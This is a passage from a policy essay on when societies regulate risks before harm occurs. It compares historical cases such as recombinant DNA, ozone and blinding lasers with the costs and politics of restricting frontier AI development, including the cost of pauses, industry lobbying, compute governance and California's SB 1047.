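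The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the proposals into guidelines in July 1976. NIH funded most of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Congress never passed a law on the subject, though the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own ordinance in 1977. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and NIH relaxed the rules.

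By that account the original fear was largely a false alarm. It did little to hold back research, since the general pause lasted only about seven months and the rules that replaced it allowed most work to continue. Some individuals lost more. Yi points out that in 1973 John Morrow, another student in Berg's laboratory, took part in a successful cloning experiment of the kind Mertz had abandoned. Morrow's senior collaborators, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, became the inventors on the patents.

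The timing also helped, because commercial interest was growing when scientists agreed on the rules, but there was no established industry to oppose them. Stanford applied for its patent in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The rules came under more strain once research teams were competing with each other. Yi reports that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them while racing to clone the gene for insulin.

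### Weapons that governments gave up early

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. They agreed to keep military bases, nuclear explosions and radioactive waste off the continent. Seven of them claimed territory there, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952, Argentines had fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. But the treaty froze the claims without settling whether they were valid, so the claimants did not have to surrender anything they already held. None of the countries had yet built a large military presence to remove.

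The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and on the Moon. Governments had some direct evidence of what nuclear explosions in space could do, because an American test in 1962 had damaged several satellites. They also had little military reason to put bombs in orbit, where they would have been more expensive and less accurate than ground-based missiles. The treaty did not restrict those missiles, so it prevented a possible extension of the arms race without making either superpower give up the weapons it relied on.

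The ban on blinding lasers required governments to stop existing programmes. By the early 1990s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and accidents had shown that a beam could permanently blind a person. Between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together military, legal and medical experts to study the likely effects of lasers designed to blind soldiers. Human Rights Watch then publicised American work on such weapons. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army was known to have blinded large numbers of soldiers with them.

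The United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that same month, and a Chinese manufacturer had been offering a blinding laser for sale. Giving up these weapons was a real but small loss for the armies concerned. The protocol still permits lasers that guide weapons or disable enemy sensors, even if they blind someone by accident. The evidence was also unusually easy to understand, because doctors knew what a strong laser does to an eye without having to see soldiers blinded in battle. The main uncertainty was how widely armies would use the weapons.

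### The order of events in the ozone agreements

Governments began negotiating the ozone treaty before the discovery of the hole over Antarctica. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978 based on this theory.

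On 22 March 1985, 28 countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It set no binding limits, but EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* explains that it gave the United Nations Environment Programme the power to begin negotiating them. Less than two months later, on 16 May, the British scientists Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published their discovery of the ozone hole. Countries adopted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, which committed industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

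The hole was therefore public knowledge for more than two years before the binding agreement, though its cause was still in dispute. The first newspaper report, in November 1985, reflected this uncertainty, according to the climate scientists' website RealClimate. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the US Senate that the protocol dealt with dangers that rested on "scientific theories rather than on proven facts". Benedick (2005) called the protocol preventive action, unlike earlier environmental treaties.

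His account probably understates the effect of the discovery. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* cites a 2015 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the protocol would have come five to ten years later without the discovery. That estimate depends on guesses about how governments would have behaved, and UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has an interest in showing that research matters. Still, a dramatic loss of ozone almost certainly had some influence on the talks. The theory was enough for a national ban on spray cans and a treaty without limits. Binding cuts followed the observation of damage, but came before scientists had firmly established the cause or anyone could identify a victim. In 1990, after the evidence against CFCs had become much stronger, governments agreed to phase them out.

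Chemical companies stood to lose most, and for years they argued that the science was too uncertain to justify controls. In 1986 the largest producer, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits. CFCs were a small part of its business, and it could expect to sell substitutes. The US government also had a favourable analysis from its Environmental Protection Agency, which estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of roughly $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer (Cass Sunstein, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2007). On those figures, the agreement would have been worth its cost even if the theory had only a 0.6% chance of being right.

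The Heritage Foundation's *Ozone* (2007) disputes that there was a disaster to avert, arguing that the predicted epidemics of skin cancer never came and that campaigners had exaggerated the threat. But the predictions assumed no controls, so the lack of an epidemic does not by itself count against the treaty. The observed destruction of ozone over Antarctica is better evidence, and it supports the theory.

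### Searching the sky for asteroids

In 1980 a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez proposed that an asteroid impact had wiped out the dinosaurs, which suggested that a large impact could destroy a civilisation. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. This focusing event harmed nobody and showed that such collisions still happen.

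In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. It met the target a little late. In 2005 Congress set the harder goal of finding 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. When that deadline passed, astronomers had found fewer than half.

The work was cheap, at about $4 million a year in the 2000s, and only taxpayers stood to lose. The evidence was also better than for most unprecedented risks. Astronomers can use impact craters and counts of known asteroids to estimate how often objects of each size will hit the Earth, although no one has ever seen a civilisation-threatening impact. The missed deadline suggests that, even with these advantages, Congress found it easier to set a target than to fund the work needed to meet it.

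### Mirror bacteria up to late 2026

Many of those campaigning against mirror bacteria would lose research opportunities themselves, as was true of many who called for the recombinant DNA pause in 1974. The biologists of 1974 wanted time to assess the danger, but Adamala and colleagues asked for a halt with no planned end.

Some specialists find the case for a halt on mirror bacteria incomplete. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that Perrin, an immunologist, thought the group had paid too little attention to the immune system's capacity to respond, the complexity of what makes a microbe dangerous, and the many drugs available. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist in the group, replied that an accidental release could devastate the world, so everyone needed to agree on how to proceed. That is a reason to settle the question before anyone builds a mirror bacterium,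 but it doesn't answer Perrin's objections.

Official bodies have since taken up the subject. The US National Academies published the proceedings of a workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes. The US funding ban followed in July. Scientists' restraint has not yet been seriously tested, because nobody is close to building a mirror bacterium.

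### What the exceptions have in common

The table compares the seven cases at the time when people acted.

| Case | What people knew | What they gave up | Who stood to lose | What served as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Rival claims had led to a minor clash | Military bases and nuclear tests on the continent | Claimant states and the superpowers | The clash, and the arms race elsewhere |
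| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | A nuclear explosion in space could damage satellites | Nuclear weapons in orbit and on the Moon | The United States and the Soviet Union | Nuclear tests and military analysis |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Bacteria could copy foreign genes, but nobody had fallen ill | Some experiments, most of them for months | The researchers and their students | Known biology of *E. coli* and tumour viruses |
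| Ozone, 1985–87 | CFCs could destroy ozone, and from May 1985 there was a hole of disputed cause | About half the use of the main CFCs | Chemical companies and their customers | Chemistry, computer models and measurements |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers could destroy sight permanently | Lasers designed to blind | A few armies and manufacturers | Accidental injuries and medical studies |
| Asteroid detection, 1998 | Large impacts had happened in the distant past | A few million dollars a year | Taxpayers | Craters, asteroid counts and the impact on Jupiter |
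| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Laboratories had made parts, but no organism | The goal of creating a mirror organism | A small group of researchers | Immunology and tests on mirror molecules |

In most of these cases, the people who had to give something up could keep what they valued most. The superpowers kept their missiles, armies kept their targeting lasers, and biologists could continue most of their experiments. The ozone agreement imposed the largest costs on private companies, but the main producer had other products and could expect a market for substitutes.

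Advocates also had a specific account of how the harm would occur, which others could check. Chemists could test whether chlorine destroys ozone, and doctors could examine a burned retina. Such evidence gives a sceptic something more definite to argue with than a general warning about new technology, though it does not prove that the harm will happen.

DuPont and the biologists at Asilomar fit the finding of Seth Baum and his colleagues at GCRI that success often depends on the support of those who stand to lose. Their comparison of global risks also suggests that people's incentives and their cultural and intellectual outlook affect how they see a risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain. Broader social and political conditions, they add, shape both the risks and the efforts to reduce them. The two Cold War treaties illustrate the effect of these conditions, because each superpower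 wanted to keep the other from gaining an advantage in a new place, a motive that had little to do with precaution for its own sake.

### How far famous cases can be trusted

One early rule is enough to show that harm doesn't always have to come first, but these seven cases aren't enough to show what makes early rules likely. They are all successes, which people tend to remember, and they leave out the warnings that never led to a rule. The features the seven cases share might be just as common among those failed warnings.

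Leaded petrol is one such failure. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that adding lead to fuel would gradually poison the public. Lead was already well understood as a poison, and several workers making the additive had recently died. The US government still allowed sales to continue, and serious restrictions did not begin until the 1970s. A plausible account of the harm was clearly not enough. The financial stakes for opponents seem to distinguish this case from the seven better, since General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont all stood to lose money if the additive was restricted. But one comparison cannot establish that this was the cause.

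After the Montreal Protocol, many people hoped that countries would repeat its success with other long-term environmental threats, but climate change proved harder. Benedick (1999) observed that disagreement had persisted since the climate talks began in 1991, and that many of the same countries were hesitant despite their earlier success. Cutting fossil fuels would affect nearly every part of their economies, whereas CFCs had a limited number of uses.

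One way around the problem is to draw cases at random, as James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues did in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They wanted to test a common belief that Europe regulates risks more cautiously than America. They compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 at random, and judged which side regulated each one more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004.

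Averaged over all 100 risks, Europe and the United States did not differ significantly in how precautionary they were. Some evidence suggested a modest shift towards greater European caution after about 1990, but for most risks the relative position did not change. Someone who looked only at genetically modified food would have concluded that Europe was far more precautionary, though the rules to keep mad cow disease out of donated blood might have suggested the opposite. In *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), Wiener and his co-editors argue that each side is selective about which risks it treats with caution.

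This is good evidence against the idea that some cultures are simply cautious and others reckless. But the researchers compared the strictness of one side's rules with the other's, which doesn't show how often rules come before harm. Both sides could have acted equally late. A study that picked early warnings at random and tracked whether each was followed by a rule, a disaster or neither would answer the question more directly.

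Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined the worry that early action is often needless. In a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, they collected 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms. After checking the evidence, they accepted that regulators had acted against a risk that was not real in only four. One was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never arrived, and the vaccine caused a rare nerve disorder in some recipients. The others were saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease.

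They judged many of the other 84 dangers to be real. In some cases the science was still unsettled, and in others there was no regulation to count as needless. Critics could fairly object that an unsettled danger may yet prove to be a false alarm, and that the agency publishing the chapter favours early action. Still, the result suggests that the critics' lists were poor evidence for their claim.

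The 88 cases were ones that somebody had already called false alarms, not a sample of all precautionary rules, so four out of 88 does not give a false alarm rate of about 5%. The low count may also partly reflect how seldom governments act early. If they acted on many more warnings, including weaker ones, they would probably make more mistakes of this kind, and a record from governments that seldom acted early is no basis for predicting how many.

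## Why is support harder to win when development is expensive?

One reason is that a more expensive measure is justified only if the harm is more likely. The $1 billion measure in the earlier example was worth having if the probability of the loss was above 0.02%. If it cost $100 billion, the probability would have to be above 2%. People who put the probability at 0.1% and at 10% could both support the measure at $1 billion without settling their disagreement, but at $100 billion, whether it is worth having depends on who is right.

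An institution is reasonable to want better evidence before giving up $100 billion. In 1974, biologists could pause some recombinant DNA experiments over a suspected danger partly because they gave up little by doing so.

High development costs also increase resistance for reasons unrelated to the danger. A company judges a rule by its own losses, although the break-even calculation should count losses to society. If a rule costs one developer $10 billion in profit and its customers buy an equally good product from a rival, society loses almost nothing, but the developer will still fight the rule to protect its $10 billion.

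### What it costs to wait

Suppose a developer has just bought $50 billion of computing equipment that will last five years, and its investors expect a return of 10% a year. The equipment loses $10 billion in value each year, and the return investors expect adds another $5 billion, for a total cost of $15 billion a year, or $1.25 billion for each month the equipment stands idle. Switching the chips off does little to preserve their value, because they lose it mainly when better chips appear.

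A developer avoids most of the loss if it can use the equipment for other work. When it stops training new models, it can use many of the same chips to run its existing models for customers. If that work is worth 80% as much as training, the pause costs $250 million a month.

Lost revenue can raise the figure, but adding all of it would count some of the loss twice, because the $1.25 billion is already what the equipment has to earn each month, after running costs, to satisfy the investors. Suppose the equipment would have brought in $3 billion a month and cost $750 million to run. Leaving it idle then loses $2.25 billion a month, so the missing revenue adds $1 billion to the original figure rather than the full $3 billion.

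The table shows the cost of a six-month pause in each case and how likely a $10 trillion loss would have to be for the pause to break even, assuming it halves the risk.

| Use of the equipment | Loss per month | Loss over six months | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | $1.25 billion | $7.5 billion | 0.15% |
| Other work worth 80% as much | $0.25 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.03% |
| Idle, when it would have been very profitable | $2.25 billion | $13.5 billion | 0.27% |

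The last column depends heavily on what the pause achieves. If people did nothing useful with the six months, the pause might mostly postpone the danger, removing perhaps 1% of it. The threshold for idle equipment would then be 7.5%.

The AI industry's spending is much larger than $50 billion. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft spent $207 billion on AI-related capital investment between July and September 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). They expected to spend close to $750 billion for the whole year. On the assumptions above, idle equipment costs 2.5% of its purchase price each month, so leaving a year's worth of this investment unused for six months would cost about $112 billion, and the break-even probability would be about 2.2%.

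That figure overstates the cost of a pause in training new models, because much of the money pays for buildings that last longer than five years and for chips used to serve customers. It still shows that a broad halt could cost as much as the expensive measure in the example. A halt only on training the largest models would cost far less, so its advocates should not need as much evidence as advocates of a broad halt.

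### Commitments that are hard to reverse

In *The social control of technology* (1980), Collingridge named entrenchment, competition, long lead times and large scale as reasons a mature technology is hard to change. His book *The Management of Scale* (1992) added heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure as warning signs. Long lead times matter because builders repeat a design before anyone has learned from the first example. If a plant takes ten years to build and its main fault appears five years after opening, companies may have spent fifteen years starting more plants with the same fault.

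Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could correct cheaply. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

Construction raises the cost of a ban even if everyone behaves rationally. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion to build and will provide services worth $6 billion after running costs. A ban before construction begins loses society $1 billion. A ban after the plant is finished loses $6 billion, because the construction money cannot be recovered. The harm must then be six times as likely to justify a ban, even though the danger and the evidence for it have not changed. People often also treat the $5 billion itself as a reason to continue, which is a mistake because only the services still to come should count.

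AI developers now sign contracts for computing power years before they know how much they will need. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 for its first public sale of shares. Since late 2025 it had committed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, regardless of how its business performed, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) cites a *New York Times* count of up to $807 billion, which includes agreements with conditions that may never be met.

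Under one group of contracts, Anthropic expected to owe about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 for computing power rented from SpaceXAI, a rival developer, Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic would still owe this money if a rule stopped it from using the computing power. It could keep paying for some time, because it held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.

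Lenders now also share the large technology companies' interest in avoiding delay. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's, quoted in *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (The Daily Upside, 2026), describe a move away from businesses that owned little besides software. Unlike a software company, which can drop a product and redeploy its programmers, a company that has borrowed to build data centres has to fill them.

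Not all shareholders want more spending, however. Business Standard reports that the four largest spenders lost $900 billion in market value the day after they announced results in October 2026, as investors worried about returns. Some investors might welcome a limit that applied to every company, because it would save money without letting a competitor get ahead.

### The industry's money in politics

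Expensive industries usually consist of a few large companies, and Olson expected the losers from a rule to organise well in that situation. Their lobbying costs little compared with what is at stake. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip designer Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, $1.53 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) takes these figures from the companies' filings, which add up to $5.79 million. The $7.5 million in the headline comes from a watchdog group that combined the filings differently, and the companies do not all use the same accounting method.

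All three amounts were quarterly records, but they were tiny. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the company spent about $1 on lobbying for every $8,000 it took in. If a lobbyist could prevent a month's delay costing $1.25 billion, the fee would be negligible compared with the savings.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the *Financial Times* that AI companies' lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about asking for government support, PYMNTS reports in *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Lobbying filings show which subjects a company raised, but not always which side it took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that spending does not show whether the lobbying worked.

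The companies and their investors spent far more on the congressional elections of November 2026, on both sides. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Both figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. From federal filings up to 20 October, CNBC counted less, about $34 million on the side of light regulation and $39 million on the side of stricter rules, according to UA.News's summary, *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

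Safety advocates also had substantial funding, but they too depended on AI money. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the $80 million raised by Public First's main committee came from Anthropic. Leading the Future had $125 million from donors who included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, and it may also expect to cope with them better than its rivals. Either way, a movement that gets half its money from one developer could lose that money if the developer changed its mind.

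The spending had uneven results. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future's allies spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written a state AI safety law, and Public First's allies spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, 39% to 35%. In the general election, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of the 48 were running in safe seats. Other large donors also did badly. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, including $205 million on a Texas Senate race that his side lost, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

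Even if both sides have the same amount to spend, opponents of a new rule have an easier task. A federal law has to pass the House and the Senate, where it usually needs 60 votes, and then avoid a presidential veto. Opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages.

### Governments and rivals with a stake in speed

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business influences governments even when it does not lobby. Officials need jobs and growth to stay in office, but companies decide where to invest. An official may therefore drop a rule for fear of driving a project elsewhere, even if no company has threatened to move one. The $750 billion that four companies planned to invest in 2026 equals more than 2% of annual American output, though they spend some of it abroad, and few governments would lightly risk losing investment on that scale.

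The same construction creates opponents. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted in November 2026 to restrict data centres, and in a CNBC survey 63% of registered voters said they would oppose one within ten miles of their home. Democratic candidates won statewide races in Texas and Ohio, where companies have built many data centres, after campaigning on voters' unease about them, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). These voters were reacting to something they could see. Limiting data centres because of electricity bills does not commit a politician to limiting AI because it might one day cause a catastrophe.

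Competition makes delay more expensive for a developer that delays alone, because many of its customers would leave for newer models elsewhere. If every developer paused, many customers would keep using the models they had. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and the company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors. The Indian Express reports in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* that an earlier draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive.

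Researchers in cheap fields compete too, but a biologist who lost the race to clone the insulin gene could start another project. An AI company that falls behind still owes rent on its data centres, so a developer has reason to oppose a restriction that binds it alone and accept the same restriction on everyone. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus roughly this way: the company would admit outside evaluators by itself, but slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Rivalry between countries is harder to deal with, because no legislature can bind a developer's competitors abroad.

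### Who can afford to produce the evidence

Expense also limits who can investigate the danger. A university immunologist can test how antibodies respond to a mirror protein, but she cannot afford to train a frontier AI model to see what goes wrong. Anthropic alone spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Few besides the developers can run such experiments, and the developers would lose money if the results justified a restriction.

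Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. The company reported that in one sample week in July 2026, 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. That share doesn't establish whether the work was adequate, and the week may not have been typical.

The problem is less severe because testing a finished model costs much less than training one. Independent researchers can therefore find faults if a developer gives them access, but they cannot easily study an unreleased model or compare two ways of training a model. A legislature that demands conclusive evidence about such questions is in effect asking the developer to provide the case against itself, unless the law also gives outsiders access or money.

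### A simulated test of cost and public concern

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models can predict the results of policies, offers some evidence that industry cost and public concern together affect which AI rules governments adopt. In an earlier version, the researchers scored eleven real measures for public concern, based on polls, and for cost to industry, based on their own judgment. Governments had adopted all three measures that combined high concern with low cost, such as bans on AI-generated voices in unsolicited phone calls. Four of the five measures that combined high cost with low concern had failed. The exception was the European Union's transparency rules for general-purpose AI.

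Of the eleven measures, all five with high costs had fairly low scores for public concern, so the effects of cost and concern are hard to separate. These five might have failed because industry fought them or because few voters cared.

The researchers also had language models play politicians, companies and members of the public, and used them to estimate whether governments would adopt a measure. They tested the estimates against 48 actual decisions from 2023 to 2025, without giving the models the outcomes. The simulation's accuracy was 77% overall, 95% on clear cases and 66% on hard ones. The researchers counted a middling probability as correct if a case was still pending or had ended in a partial result, which probably raised the accuracy. Some of the decisions may also have been in the models' training data, although the models did well on invented cases too.

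In the same simulation, a licence for training frontier models had an 8% chance of adoption in ordinary conditions and an 82% chance after an AI-related attack on the electricity grid. For a much lighter duty to report large training runs, the chance rose from 18% to 82%. Le and colleagues describe these numbers as scenario estimates, not empirical predictions, and present the adoption model as a superseded pilot, "not as a current claim". The results fit what Kingdon and Birkland found about policy windows and disasters, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be, since the simulated politicians may simply repeat what political scientists have written.

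### Nuclear power and deep-sea mining

Civil nuclear power shows how governments behave when they have invested in a technology. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. A study it published in 1957 estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would not cover losses of that size. Congress responded in the same year by capping the industry's liability at $560 million per accident, most of which the government would pay. This protected investors from the possible harm, and construction went ahead.

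The commission later sponsored a new estimate, which suggested that an accident could be much worse, but did not publish it until 1973. This evidence was also hard for outsiders to produce, because few had the data or the computers to make the estimate themselves. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency.

Nuclear safety rules nevertheless became much stricter before any American reactor accident had demonstrably harmed the public. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy analyst Charles Komanoff found that the real construction cost per unit of nuclear capacity more than doubled between plants completed in 1971 and those completed in 1978. He attributed most of the increase to regulators' efforts to keep the total risk down as the number of reactors grew. The high cost of plants also helped their opponents, who could sometimes defeat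 a plant by prolonging the argument over it, because a utility that had borrowed billions paid interest during every delay. After 1978, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades, though slower growth in electricity demand also contributed.

Money already spent on a project does not always secure its approval. In November 1978, less than five months before the Three Mile Island accident, Austrian voters rejected the opening of a completed nuclear plant at Zwentendorf by 50.5% to 49.5%. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and the plant never operated. But Zwentendorf was Austria's first commercial nuclear plant, so no household yet relied on nuclear electricity and the country had no large nuclear workforce to defend it.

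Deep-sea mining is also expensive, but no industry depends on it yet. Companies want to collect potato-sized lumps of rock, rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, from the Pacific seabed four to six kilometres down. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, mining in international waters requires a contract from the International Seabed Authority, an organisation of member states. Companies in countries that have joined the convention therefore cannot start mining and argue about the rules later, but the United States has not joined.

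In 2021 Nauru, an island state that sponsored a mining company, used a treaty provision that gave the authority two years to finish its rules. The deadline passed, and the authority's meetings in July 2025 ended without a mining code. By then 37 countries supported a ban, moratorium or pause. BMW, Volvo, Google and Samsung's battery maker had promised in 2021 not to use deep-sea metals until people understood the environmental risks.

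Most of these countries lost little by supporting a pause on seabed mining, because they had no seabed mines to close and companies could get the metals on land. Chile, which backed a long pause, is the world's largest copper producer and would gain from having one fewer competitor. Supporters of the pause therefore included a country with a large economic stake in it, which is rare for policies against harms that have not yet happened.

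Here too the developer paid for much of the evidence. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, tested a collecting machine in 2022 and paid scientists to study the seabed before and after. In 2025 the scientists reported 37% fewer animals and 32% fewer species in the machine's tracks. A company can therefore finance research that damages its case, at least if independent scientists are free to publish it.

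The international delay has not ended efforts to mine the seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law, and The Metals Company applied within days. In January 2026 the US government changed its rules to let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining at the same time. In a December 2025 budget agreement, Norway instead postponed its first licences for mining its own seabed. Other countries' restraint gave the United States a chance to mine first and secure a supply of metals that it did not want to buy from China.

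These two histories suggest that the total cost of a technology matters less than how much of the money people have already spent and who depends on it. Seabed mining is expensive, yet governments restrained it before it began. American nuclear power had public money and a sympathetic regulator from the start. Two cases cannot prove this, and the treaty's requirement for a contract probably helped seabed mining's opponents a great deal.

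### Whether expense makes control easier

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that expense helps regulators. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a noticeable amount of electricity. Officials can count the chips and deny them to particular buyers. A few companies design the chips, one Taiwanese firm makes most of the advanced ones, and one Dutch firm supplies the machines needed to print their finest patterns. Regulators would have to watch only a few places, whereas in the 1970s anyone with an ordinary biology laboratory could have joined DNA molecules.

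This is a good argument about enforcement, but easier monitoring may make up for only part of the difference in cost. The $1 billion measure had a probability threshold of 0.2% when weak compliance meant it removed only a twentieth of the risk. A well-enforced $100 billion measure that removes half the risk has a threshold of 2%, ten times as high.

The advantage may also be temporary. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by about four months. Training the newest model remains expensive, but developers keep finding cheaper ways to match models that were recently the best. Once thousands of people have copied a model, nobody can recall it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the subjects whose risks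 have tended to be hardest to manage.

High development costs make monitoring easier more than they help win support, because they limit development to a few companies, which can more easily organise against a rule. Easier monitoring can help win support indirectly, since a developer or a country may accept a limit if it can check that its rivals are obeying. It would then no longer fear falling behind, but it would still lose the benefits of whatever the limit forbids.

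In October 2022 the US government barred sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, before anyone had suffered the military harm it feared. The controls were enforceable because there were few suppliers, though smuggling continued. Nvidia lost sales and later took a $5.5 billion charge on a single type of chip, as Le and colleagues note. The government accepted that cost because it wanted to slow a rival, and both parties supported the controls. A rule that also slowed American developers could be enforced through the same suppliers, but it would need another source of support.

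## How did rules on catastrophic AI risk fare before July 2026?

California came close to imposing such a rule on American developers in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February, and it passed the Assembly in August with 48 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). No AI system had yet caused the kind of disaster the bill was meant to prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener that addressed much the same danger.

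### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain other causes. These included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and conduct by a loosely supervised model that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

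Before training a model, a developer had to have protections against theft and a way to shut the model down promptly, and had to write a safety protocol that set out the tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The bill prohibited use or release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year.

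Companies that rent out computing power would also have had to identify any customer buying enough of it to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off. A new state board would have approved changes to the thresholds.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum was $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for each later one. The ban on release could have cost a developer more than the fine, because developers such as Anthropic earn most of their revenue from recent models.

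### The objection and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Some opponents argued that nobody had seen the harms it described. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter to Newsom in which Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, and several colleagues said there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Lofgren was right about the models of 2024, but the bill's supporters were worried mainly about later ones.

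Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. He said this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, and that it lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, by which he seems to have meant evidence about how its capabilities were developing.

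He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. But he also pointed to more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks". The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills sent to him that session. The first ones he signed covered topics such as deepfake nudes, AI imitations of celebrities and election tampering.

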